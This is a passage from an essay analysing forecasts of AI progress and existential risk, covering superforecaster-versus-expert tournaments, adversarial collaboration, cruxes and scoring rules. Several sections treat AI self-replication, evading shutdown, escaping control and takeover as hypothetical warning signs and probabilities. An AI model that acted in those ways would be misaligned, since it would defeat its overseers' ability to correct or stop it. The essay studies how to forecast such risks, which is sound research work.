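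Combining all the questions into one score could also hide a link between accuracy and concern about AI. A participant who expects technology to advance quickly would tend to do well on the AI questions and badly on the climate technology questions, and might also worry more about AI. The successes and failures would partly cancel out in the combined score, leaving a correlation near zero. Comparing estimates of AI risk with accuracy on the AI questions alone would avoid this problem, but there are only a few of those questions, and most of them depend on each other.

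A later survey, confined to AI, found no clear link between how soon people expected powerful AI and how accurately they predicted near-term progress. The website AI Digest asked 421 volunteers to predict how AI would progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared those who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 with those who expected this later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This agrees with the XPT's result, though the survey covered only one year, and people who expect powerful AI soon aren't always the ones who fear it most.

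### How worried forecasters did on AI

Most of the AI Digest's volunteers were far gloomier than the superforecasters. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at everything would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. If gloomy people exaggerate AI's abilities, this group should have predicted too much progress.

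| Test | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. The volunteers also predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

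The volunteers also overestimated how worried the public would become about technology. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the actual figure was about 0.6%.

These results show that people can be very worried about AI without overestimating its short-term progress. They don't show that the volunteers are better forecasters than the XPT's participants, because the volunteers were forecasting one year ahead instead of two or three, and they already knew how fast language models had improved since 2022.

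### What LEAP's forecasts show so far

LEAP began too recently to have much of a record, but some of its forecasts have already proved too low. Its fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, asked about the best score that AI would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which was about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

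According to a reader's comment on that report, the hard set behind these percentages had only 15 problems. When the institute asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that none of those four had solved. A model that solves five of 15 problems might have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62% on problems of the same kind. The experts were too cautious, but by less than the gap between 14% and 33% suggests.

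In its summary of this question, the institute gives no median for the superforecasters, but it reports that a quarter of them expected at least 60% by 2030, so not all of them were cautious. Across the whole wave, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and when they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. If that was also true here, the experts were a little closer.

The superforecasters expected slightly more progress than the experts on a question from the eighth wave. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by the time those tasks take a human expert. The question was about the longest task any system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of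 the public 3 hours.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. As the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out, this was already close to what the experts and superforecasters expected for December. The question is about the longest time achieved, so the final answer can't be lower than that. If it is above 3.5 hours, the superforecasters will have come closest, but only six minutes closer than the experts.

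The groups differ more on eight-hour tasks, with median dates of 2028 for the superforecasters and 2030 for the experts. The 80% figure doubled while the survey was open. One new model can cause a jump like that without changing the long-run rate, but if progress continues at near this speed, both dates will be too late, the experts' by more.

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did. They seem to have learned from those forecasts, or from the events that made them look bad. In LEAP, their expectations of AI's importance in 2040 have risen about twice as much as the experts', roughly halving the gap between the two groups. LEAP's superforecasters aren't necessarily the people who took part in 2022, but they also qualified through geopolitical tournaments, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through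 His AI Progress Forecasts* explains.

In its fifth wave, LEAP asked when AI will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark for AI forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes the question and objects to calling the superforecasters' answers "bullish". In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on the benchmark. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports this and admits that a year earlier he hadn't thought AI was close. A statistical tie doesn't settle when AI will beat superforecasters, but it makes distant dates look less likely.

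On this evidence, neither group has a clear lead in LEAP. The experts did better on AI in the XPT, and the superforecasters have a tiny advantage on METR's measure. More consistently, both groups have underestimated AI progress.

### Questions due in 2030

The next large set of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. They include:

- whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists, to which the superforecasters gave 1% and the experts 9%
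- when the first publicly known advanced AI appears
- American spending on computer research and development, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services
- the share of people in the labour force in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries
- the change in global surface temperature, and the share of electricity from solar and wind power
- the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air
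- the number of international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, which both groups expected to be about two
- whether anyone uses a nuclear weapon and causes significant casualties.

Bostrom's verdict could separate the groups more sharply than the Olympiad did, because the experts gave a yes nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. But it depends on his judgement of a disputed term, so the losing side could easily dismiss the result. The economic questions are harder to dispute, and they bear on whether AI is changing the world or only passing tests. The question about health emergencies will do little to distinguish the groups, because both gave nearly the same answer.

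The institute plans to use these results to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on existential risk. It won't learn much from the 2030 forecasts of existential risk themselves, because most were very low. If one person gives a disaster a 0.1% chance by 2030 and another gives it 1%, a reader who trusted them equally should shift only to 50.2% trust in the first and 49.8% in the second if the disaster doesn't happen.

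## Why did debate not close the gap?

Experts and superforecasters in the XPT had four months to debate, with prizes for persuasive arguments, but the superforecasters did not become more pessimistic about existential risk and the experts did not become less so. The experts' evidence should have swayed the superforecasters if the experts were more pessimistic because they knew more, and good counterarguments should have swayed the experts if they were merely biased. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the organisers went back to a few participants. According to Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, these participants mostly stuck to their answers.

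### What participants remember

Peter McCluskey, the worried superforecaster, blames the tournament's design. The organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions and asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 of them. He would have preferred a few central questions, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He also noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of them. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. That person began to imagine the problem might be solvable after McCluskey pointed him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

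Rosenberg and colleagues quote another participant, Damien Laird, who saw comments and chat messages dwindle over the months. Another complained that only about a third of his group joined the discussion at all, but a fourth remembered the best exchanges coming late. About half of the experts dropped out, which must have reduced the discussion, but that can't explain why those who stayed didn't change their minds. Team loyalty may have played a part, since experts and superforecasters first discussed the questions in separate groups. But these participants complain about too little debate, not about people siding with their own group.

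McCluskey guesses that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact was about how powerful AI would become this century. That can't explain all of the disagreement, because the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI stayed well below the experts' even when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070.

### A second attempt

In April and May 2023 the institute tested whether a better conversation would narrow the gap. It ran an adversarial collaboration between two groups of eleven, in which opponents show that they can describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The institute picked them from XPT participants who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and argued well for that estimate. The concerned group were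 AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the eight-week project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists in three sessions. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views.

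Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

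The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six credited the response of politicians and the public to AI, which was growing quickly that spring. One of these specialists went from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures in the field had signed a public statement about the danger, which the specialist took as a sign that society would act. The sceptics moved in both directions, so their median rose slightly while their mean fell.

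The institute's recruitment made a large shift unlikely. The sceptics had already heard months of argument in the XPT and still put the risk below 1%, so the group was unlikely to include people who are easily persuaded by such arguments. The result shows that settled views can survive a long and careful debate, but it is weaker evidence about people who haven't made up their minds.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main problem. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists mostly matched. Both groups knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for worry is largely theoretical. Both knew that the concerned group thought AI was improving fast and that nobody knew how to make it reliably pursue human goals, which researchers call the alignment problem. One of the sceptics'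 arguments, that 2100 is too soon, is missing from the institute's list of what the concerned group attributed to them, although some concerned participants mentioned delays in putting AI to use. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that being able to summarise an argument is a modest test of understanding.

Other adversarial collaborations also often end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one and asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

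### The search for cruxes

Since arguments weren't closing the gap, the participants looked for cruxes, which are questions about the future whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk by 2100. Nearly all of them would be answered by 2030. The participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of the best 33, and about an hour on each of four that the organisers had worked out in more detail.

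For each question, participants gave the chance that the answer would be yes, and their estimate of the risk if it was. The organisers calculated the rest, because a consistent person's two possible future estimates must average out to her present one:

estimate if no = (present estimate − chance of yes × estimate if yes) / (1 − chance of yes)

Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if it does she will raise her estimate to 28%. Her estimate if it doesn't must then be 15.7%. To score the question, the organisers measured how much of her uncertainty the answer would remove on average. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is its entropy:

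*H* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

Alice's uncertainty is 0.500 now. It would be 0.593 after a yes and 0.435 after a no, for an expected value of 0.490. Learning the answer would therefore remove about 2% of her uncertainty, whereas learning whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it. This was typical of the concerned group's better questions. For each person's own best question, the median reduction was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

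These are the median answers for some of the questions, all due by 2030:

| Event | Chance of it: concerned | Chance of it: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
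| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Most people who have studied it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| The American economy grows by an average of 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

The question about METR did the most to bring the groups together, but it still wouldn't bring them very close. The organisers illustrated this with two participants they called Blake, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned and put it at 22.9%. If METR finds these abilities, Yael's estimate will rise to 30.5% and Blake's will barely move, widening the gap. If it doesn't, Yael's will fall to 19.4%, narrowing it. Their combined views give a 22% chance that METR finds them, so the expected gap after 2030 is about 21.7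 percentage points, 1 point less than now. On the institute's logarithmic measure, learning the answer would remove 5.35% of their disagreement.

A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1% and leave the median concerned participant's at about 25%. The ratio between the two would fall from about 250 to about 25, but the difference in percentage points would hardly change.

Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. Rapid American growth, a partisan split over AI and a law requiring tests before release wouldn't change either group's median estimate. Learning whether alignment researchers had become calmer would probably widen the gap. Most of the concerned participants would worry less if the researchers had become calmer and more if they hadn't, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't react either way. Both groups thought the researchers were unlikely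 to become calmer, so the concerned group would probably end up more worried.

The two groups had very different expectations for 2030, but those differences explained little of their disagreement about 2100. This is partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1% or above, so no single question could be expected to move the sceptics far. The organisers also asked about events one at a time, and three alarming events together might persuade someone when one alone would not.

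The figures may also be poor predictions, because participants may not know what would change their minds. Their estimates could move much more or much less by 2030 than they expect. The concerned participants mostly said that new policies wouldn't change their estimates much, yet some of them lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers were paying attention. They were also asked how they would respond if AI killed people in two incidents of increasing size. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that such incidents would raise their estimate of the risk to 37%. After an hour's thought, the median was 17%, below the group's starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

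### Agreement over a thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half of humanity, and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
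| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group's median forecast was a 40% chance of a bad outcome over the whole millennium, and the sceptics' was 30%. This suggests that the groups disagree mostly about when AI will become dangerous. 80,000 Hours highlighted the finding in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* in September 2024.

But the organisers changed both the period and the list of outcomes. The first row shows the effect of the list alone, because it keeps the deadline of 2100. With milder disasters added, the concerned group's estimate was less than five times the sceptics', down from hundreds of times. The wider list did not narrow the gap in percentage points, which closed only when the period was longer. The groups therefore disagree about both the timing and the severity of the harm.

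The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed least about people misusing AI in ways that make life much worse by 2100, to which the sceptics gave 4% and the concerned group 2%. They disagreed most about AI deliberately wiping out humanity by then, to which the sceptics gave 0.02% and the concerned group 12%. When the threshold was the death of 60% of humanity instead of extinction, the sceptics still gave only 1% and the concerned group 32%, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the gap.

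Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, and three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen.

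The sceptics expected such a long delay partly because they thought some important tasks would still need people, as self-driving cars had shown, and that robots would lag behind software. They also thought companies might find powerful AI too expensive to use, or governments might hold it back. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 without deploying it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%.

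Forecasting a thousand years ahead is even harder than forecasting to 2100, and agreement on such a forecast may partly reflect shared ignorance. Two people with no idea what 2800 will be like could easily both give middling answers. The sceptics' 7.6% for this century is more informative, because it shows that people who think extinction very unlikely can still believe AI might do serious damage.

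### Which explanations have evidence?

The best-supported explanation is that the groups have different expectations about how fast the world changes. 80,000 Hours summarises the sceptics' view as one of gradual change in a resilient world, and the concerned group's as one of more abrupt shifts. Participants' forecasts of economic growth fit this explanation. They estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, which is several times its normal rate. The two groups' estimates did not overlap, ranging from 15% to 75% in the concerned group and from 0.1% to 11.2% among the sceptics. Agreement about growth would still not settle the argument about risk. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would indicate greater danger, eight thought it would indicate less, often because it would show that people could control powerful AI, and four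 thought it would make no difference.

The disagreement over how fast change will come is also close to the disagreement we are trying to explain. Expecting slow change goes with a low estimate of the risk, but that doesn't explain why one careful person expects it and another doesn't.

A different burden of proof could produce a large gap without any disagreement about the facts. One concerned participant noticed that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while people like her list the things that must go right for it to survive. Suppose there are five steps, each with a 50% chance:

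- if all five must go wrong for extinction to happen, its probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%
- if all five must go right for humanity to survive, the probability of extinction is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

The steps in the two lists differ and aren't independent, so real estimates won't mirror each other as these do. Still, three sceptics named the long chain of events as their main disagreement, which is good evidence that they reasoned this way. But the framing may not have come first, since someone who already thinks extinction unlikely will naturally ask what would have to go wrong.

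People often describe the dispute as one between base rates and causal arguments, and the cruxes partly support this description. The concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 2% if specialists accepted a theoretical solution to alignment, while the sceptics' median wouldn't change. The sceptics responded more to demonstrations, such as METR's tests or an AI influencing an election by itself. A sceptic at 0.1% has little room to fall, which may explain some of the indifference to good news, but not all of it, since she could still have halved her estimate.

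Both groups used base rates, but they drew them from different past cases. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, though one member lowered her estimate after learning more about how often this had happened. The sceptics preferred comparisons with earlier technologies and with failed predictions of disaster, such as those about the Y2K computer bug. So the groups disagreed partly about which past cases resemble advanced AI, and counting cases cannot resolve that disagreement.

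They also disagreed about whom to believe. Each group's best crux resolving by 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The concerned group would learn something if superforecasters became more worried, but the median sceptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think people probably treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence, though their data can't distinguish this from loyalty.

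Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, may help explain the gap, but this is still conjecture. The XPT's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, and a commenter noticed that four of them were exactly 5%, not far from the experts' eventual 3%. But the superforecasters had the same material and gave 0.38%, so anchoring could explain the gap only if the experts were more suggestible, which nobody has tested. A participant whose own estimate was 22% suspected the opposite effect. He thought people had taken Toby Ord's 10% as the most extreme respectable answer and hadn't dared to go above it, in which case anchoring made the experts' median too low. His suspicion is reasonable, because the public's answers changed enormously with the format of the question. A simple experiment could test for anchoring by showing different participants different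 lists of earlier estimates.

There is even less evidence about temperament. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, and suggested that they might be more conscientious. Some early readers of its report guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. Nobody gave the participants a personality test. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters with long practice at answering questions on schedule, so their punctuality may come more from that practice than from whatever makes them sceptical that AI will kill everyone.

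## Can a good short-range record vouch for an extinction forecast?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about elections, wars and prices, mostly less than two years ahead. People who use that record to favor the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 over the AI experts' 3% assume that forecasting skill carries over to a new subject, a much longer period and a much rarer kind of event. Some evidence suggests that it survives a change of subject, and sometimes a longer period, but nobody has shown that it extends to events this rare.

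### What could carry over

The case for trusting a short-range record on extinction is that good forecasters succeed through general habits. They start from how often similar events have happened, split a question into parts, change their estimates in small steps and don't believe a story just because it is vivid. These habits should help with extinction forecasts, where vivid stories are common and data are scarce. An expert who has often imagined an AI takeover may find it too easy to believe, while someone used to asking how likely each step is may not. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's results on AI risk with the Forecasting Research Institute, adds that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than domain experts.

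There is direct evidence that superforecasters' skill extends beyond geopolitics. In June 2021, Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked 17 superforecasters and 1,284 paid volunteers to predict ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). The median superforecaster beat the median volunteer in the group competing for an accuracy prize by about a third of a standard deviation. But part of this lead may have come from extra effort, since the superforecasters spent a median of 135 minutes on the survey and the volunteers in that group spent 41. The forecasts also extended less than four weeks ahead.

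There is less evidence on longer periods. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) quotes Tetlock admitting in 2015 that there was no evidence geopolitical forecasters could predict anything ten years out beyond the obvious. Tetlock's later 25-year study was more encouraging about slow-moving matters such as nuclear proliferation, but specialists did best on these, and the generalists in the study weren't superforecasters.

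### What might not

Sempere is a successful forecaster, but he doubts that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range questions. Forecasters improve by predicting, checking and correcting, and nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100. Forecasters may also learn habits that only work over short periods, such as expecting things to change slowly, which is sensible for the next month but may be a mistake for the next 50 years. Those who picked up this habit while technology was comparatively stagnant might not realise when to drop it.

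He gives the example of a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. Suppose one forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%. In a quiet year the first has a Brier score of 0.0004 and the second a perfect 0. In a year with a catastrophe the first scores 0.96 and the second 1. The forecaster who says 0% is wrong but has the better score until the first catastrophe, and there is a 67% chance that none happens in 20 years. If the catastrophe is extinction, the recorded scores will always favor the 0% forecast, because no one would survive to score the year it happens.

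A change of subject may matter more than it did in the 2021 experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should become more worried about aliens, because skill at forecasting elections is such weak evidence of skill at forecasting alien landings. They think extinction from AI is similarly unlike anything forecasters have practised on. The comparison is a little unfair, since superforecasters in the XPT spent months studying the question and wrote down their reasons, but readers who find those reasons convincing no longer need the forecasters' track record.

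General forecasting habits may also matter less over long periods. Sempere cites a review by Dan Luu, a blogger who checked futurists' old predictions. The accurate futurists knew their subject deeply and learned from their mistakes, while the inaccurate ones applied a few big ideas to everything. On the XPT's resolved questions, which are closer to existential risk than elections are, superforecasters have not been more accurate overall than the experts, even when forecasting two or three years ahead.

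### Why waiting won't settle it

If the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100, then

chance of surviving *t* years = (1 − risk by 2100)^(*t*/78)

The experts' 3% implies a 99.61% chance of surviving the first ten years, and the superforecasters' 0.38% implies a 99.95% chance. Ten years without extinction would multiply the odds in favour of the superforecasters' figure by 0.9995/0.9961, or about 1.003. A reader who began by thinking the two figures equally likely to be right would then give the superforecasters' figure a 50.1% chance of being the right one.

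Even humanity's survival to 2100 would shift the odds toward the lower figure by only 2.7%. To become 95% sure of that figure this way, the reader would have to see about 110 planets like Earth all survive the century.

Both groups put most of the risk in the second half of the century rather than spreading it evenly. Hadshar reports that the experts' median forecast for extinction from AI was 0.02% by 2030 and 1.1% by 2050, while the superforecasters' was 0.0001% and 0.03%. The coming years will therefore provide even less evidence than the calculation suggests. Surviving until 2030 would shift the odds by about 0.02%.

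Extinction itself would favour the experts' figure by about eight to one, but nobody would be there to draw the conclusion.

Scoring forecasters on other rare events could in principle help, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it would take too many questions. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, which is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. One always reports it, while the other never gives a forecast below 1%. Each would have to answer about a trillion questions under the Brier score, or a hundred million under the logarithmic score, for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score.

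Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between the questions outweigh the tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, a similar calculation shows that about 80,000 would be enough under the Brier score. The forecasters would disagree on only about 800 of those, the ones about events with a probability below 1%. A large but feasible tournament limited to unlikely events could therefore detect someone who habitually exaggerates small risks. It still wouldn't show whether a forecaster who is good at judging, say, dam failures and coups is also good at judging extinction.

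### Learning from warning signs

Questions about warning signs can separate the two views much faster. For example, the concerned participants in the institute's adversarial collaboration gave a 25% chance that tests would show by 2030 that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, and the sceptics gave 1%. A yes would multiply the odds in favour of the concerned group's view of AI by 25, taking a reader from 50% to 96%. A no would take the same reader to 57% in favour of the sceptics, and even that would be far more informative than ten years of survival.

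But the answer would only show who understands AI's abilities better. The chance of extinction can be split into two parts for any warning sign:

P(extinction) = P(sign) × P(extinction if sign) + P(no sign) × P(extinction if no sign)

Events can test the probability a forecaster gives to a warning sign, but the probability that extinction follows from that sign remains a judgement. Someone who correctly expects AI to evade shutdown could still be wrong that this leads to extinction. Forecasters can therefore also be asked about the next step, such as whether people regain control of a system that has escaped, and then the step after that. From May 2022 to October 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with such sequences, which it calls conditional trees, and interviewed 24 people to find good questions about advanced AI. Each resolved question leaves less of the argument to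 judgement, although the last step, the death of nearly everyone, always remains untested.

Questions about warning signs also suit forecasters' proven abilities. According to the newsletter Predictions, Tetlock and two colleagues once advised forecasters to concentrate on questions whose answers have a probability between 10% and 90%. Most people put the probability of extinction far below that range, but many warning signs fall within it.

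For some dangers, small events are a reasonable guide to large ones. Astronomers can combine observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often a very large one will occur. But the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to give a good trend line, and that any trend would describe present-day systems instead of the future ones people fear. A count of AI accidents would probably suggest a tiny risk of extinction even if the true risk were higher, so warning signs have to come from the abilities and behaviour that would make a disaster possible.

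Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a forecast of a high risk persuades governments to act and the disaster never happens, the forecaster will look like an alarmist. Sempere notes that asking forecasters to estimate the risk if nobody acts would avoid this, but nobody could score their answers.

Better short-range forecasts would be useful even if they never settled the argument about 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that even modest improvements to forecasts only one to five years ahead would save an enormous number of lives in expectation. That is plausible, because governments make most of their decisions over such periods.

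### Rewarding people for predicting each other

The XPT's organisers rewarded intersubjective accuracy, or skill at predicting other people's forecasts, through a method called reciprocal scoring. In its basic form it works like this:

1. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group.
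3. The organisers compare each prediction with that median, and pay more the smaller the squared difference.

The hope is that people who expect the other group to look for the truth will look for it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people can converge on without talking to each other.

But forecasters could also converge on a Schelling point other than accuracy. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three forecasters who have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If everyone expects zero, nobody gains by working harder. If one of them always does the serious work and the other two know it, those two can win only by doing it too.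 This solution also requires everyone who does the work to reach the same answer, and experts and superforecasters in the XPT reached very different answers after a great deal of work.

The method has other weaknesses. Someone who thinks the other group is too optimistic earns more by predicting that group's optimistic forecast than by giving a less optimistic one. Someone who has information that the others lack has an incentive to ignore it. To address this, Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. They also suggest anonymous teams, to stop friends in different groups from agreeing on their answers in advance.

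Their 2021 experiment tested whether the incentive works. They told one group of volunteers that the most accurate would win $100, another that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that a lottery would decide who won. Both groups with an incentive beat the lottery group by almost a fifth of a standard deviation, and they did not differ significantly from each other on the main measure. On a second measure, which also scored how well people judged their own uncertainty, those rewarded for accuracy did slightly better.

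Predicting other people's forecasts can be almost as good an incentive as predicting events, at least for oil prices and infections three weeks ahead. For those questions, anyone could look up last week's figures and would expect a superforecaster to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the method assumes more effort brings people closer to the truth, which they doubt for extinction from AI. They add that future participants can now easily copy the XPT's published medians.

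In the XPT, people gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of what others would say. They therefore had no financial reason to distort their own forecasts about 2100, but they also earned nothing for getting them right. The institute then compared everyone's median forecasts with those of the best fifth at predicting others, which was 16 superforecasters and five AI experts:

| Event caused by AI by 2100 | All experts | Best-scoring experts | All superforecasters | Best-scoring superforecasters |
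|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 3% | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.24% | 0.38% | 0.088% |

Among both experts and superforecasters, those who were better at predicting others' forecasts thought extinction less likely. The experts who were best at this thought it even less likely than the typical superforecaster did. Hadshar reports some evidence that people with this skill are also more accurate about short-range events. If that held for long-range events too, it would be a reason to prefer the lower estimates.

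That is a big assumption, and a median of five experts is fragile. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, while the two groups did about equally well at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters belong to a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts, so they may simply know what their friends think.

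This can't explain why the less worried experts scored better than their colleagues, but the scoring rule might. People tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose one expert believes the risk is 20%, another believes it is 0.001%, and each expects everyone else to agree. The first will miss the two groups' medians by 17 and almost 20 percentage points, and the second by only 3 and 0.4. If the score uses squared differences in percentage points, the second expert will do far better, even though their guess for the superforecasters is too low by a factor of almost 400. A link between good scores and low estimates could therefore appear even if neither expert knew anything about what other people believe.

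Predictions doubts that skill at predicting opinions can substitute for accuracy, and treats the tournament's long-range forecasts as more like opinion polls. The results so far support this view. On the XPT questions that have resolved, participants who were more accurate about events were no less worried about the long-term risks. This removes the main reason to read the table as evidence that the risk is low, though it doesn't refute the institute's hope for reciprocal scoring.

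### Another group with a good record

The forecasting team Samotsvety recruited most of its members for their strong records on public forecasting platforms, and a few of them are superforecasters. Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe happens before sufficiently advanced AI exists. That figure combines the answers of 11 forecasters, which ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

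Some members joined through social connections, so the team has more effective altruists than it otherwise would. The team also calculated the result for the five forecasters who hadn't been highly engaged in the movement before joining, and got 14%, so community ties might explain part of the difference from the XPT's superforecasters, but probably not most of it.

Samotsvety expects powerful AI much sooner than the XPT superforecasters do. It gave a 32% chance that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to transform the world as much, would arrive within 20 years. In a survey after the XPT, the median superforecaster gave 13% to a similar event by 2070. They also disagree about the danger. Assuming that such AI arrives by 2070, Samotsvety put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 38%, while the median XPT superforecaster put extinction by 2100 at 1%. An existential catastrophe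 needn't kill everyone, so the true gap is smaller than 38 to 1, but it would close only if nearly all of the risk in Samotsvety's 38% came from catastrophes that humanity survives.

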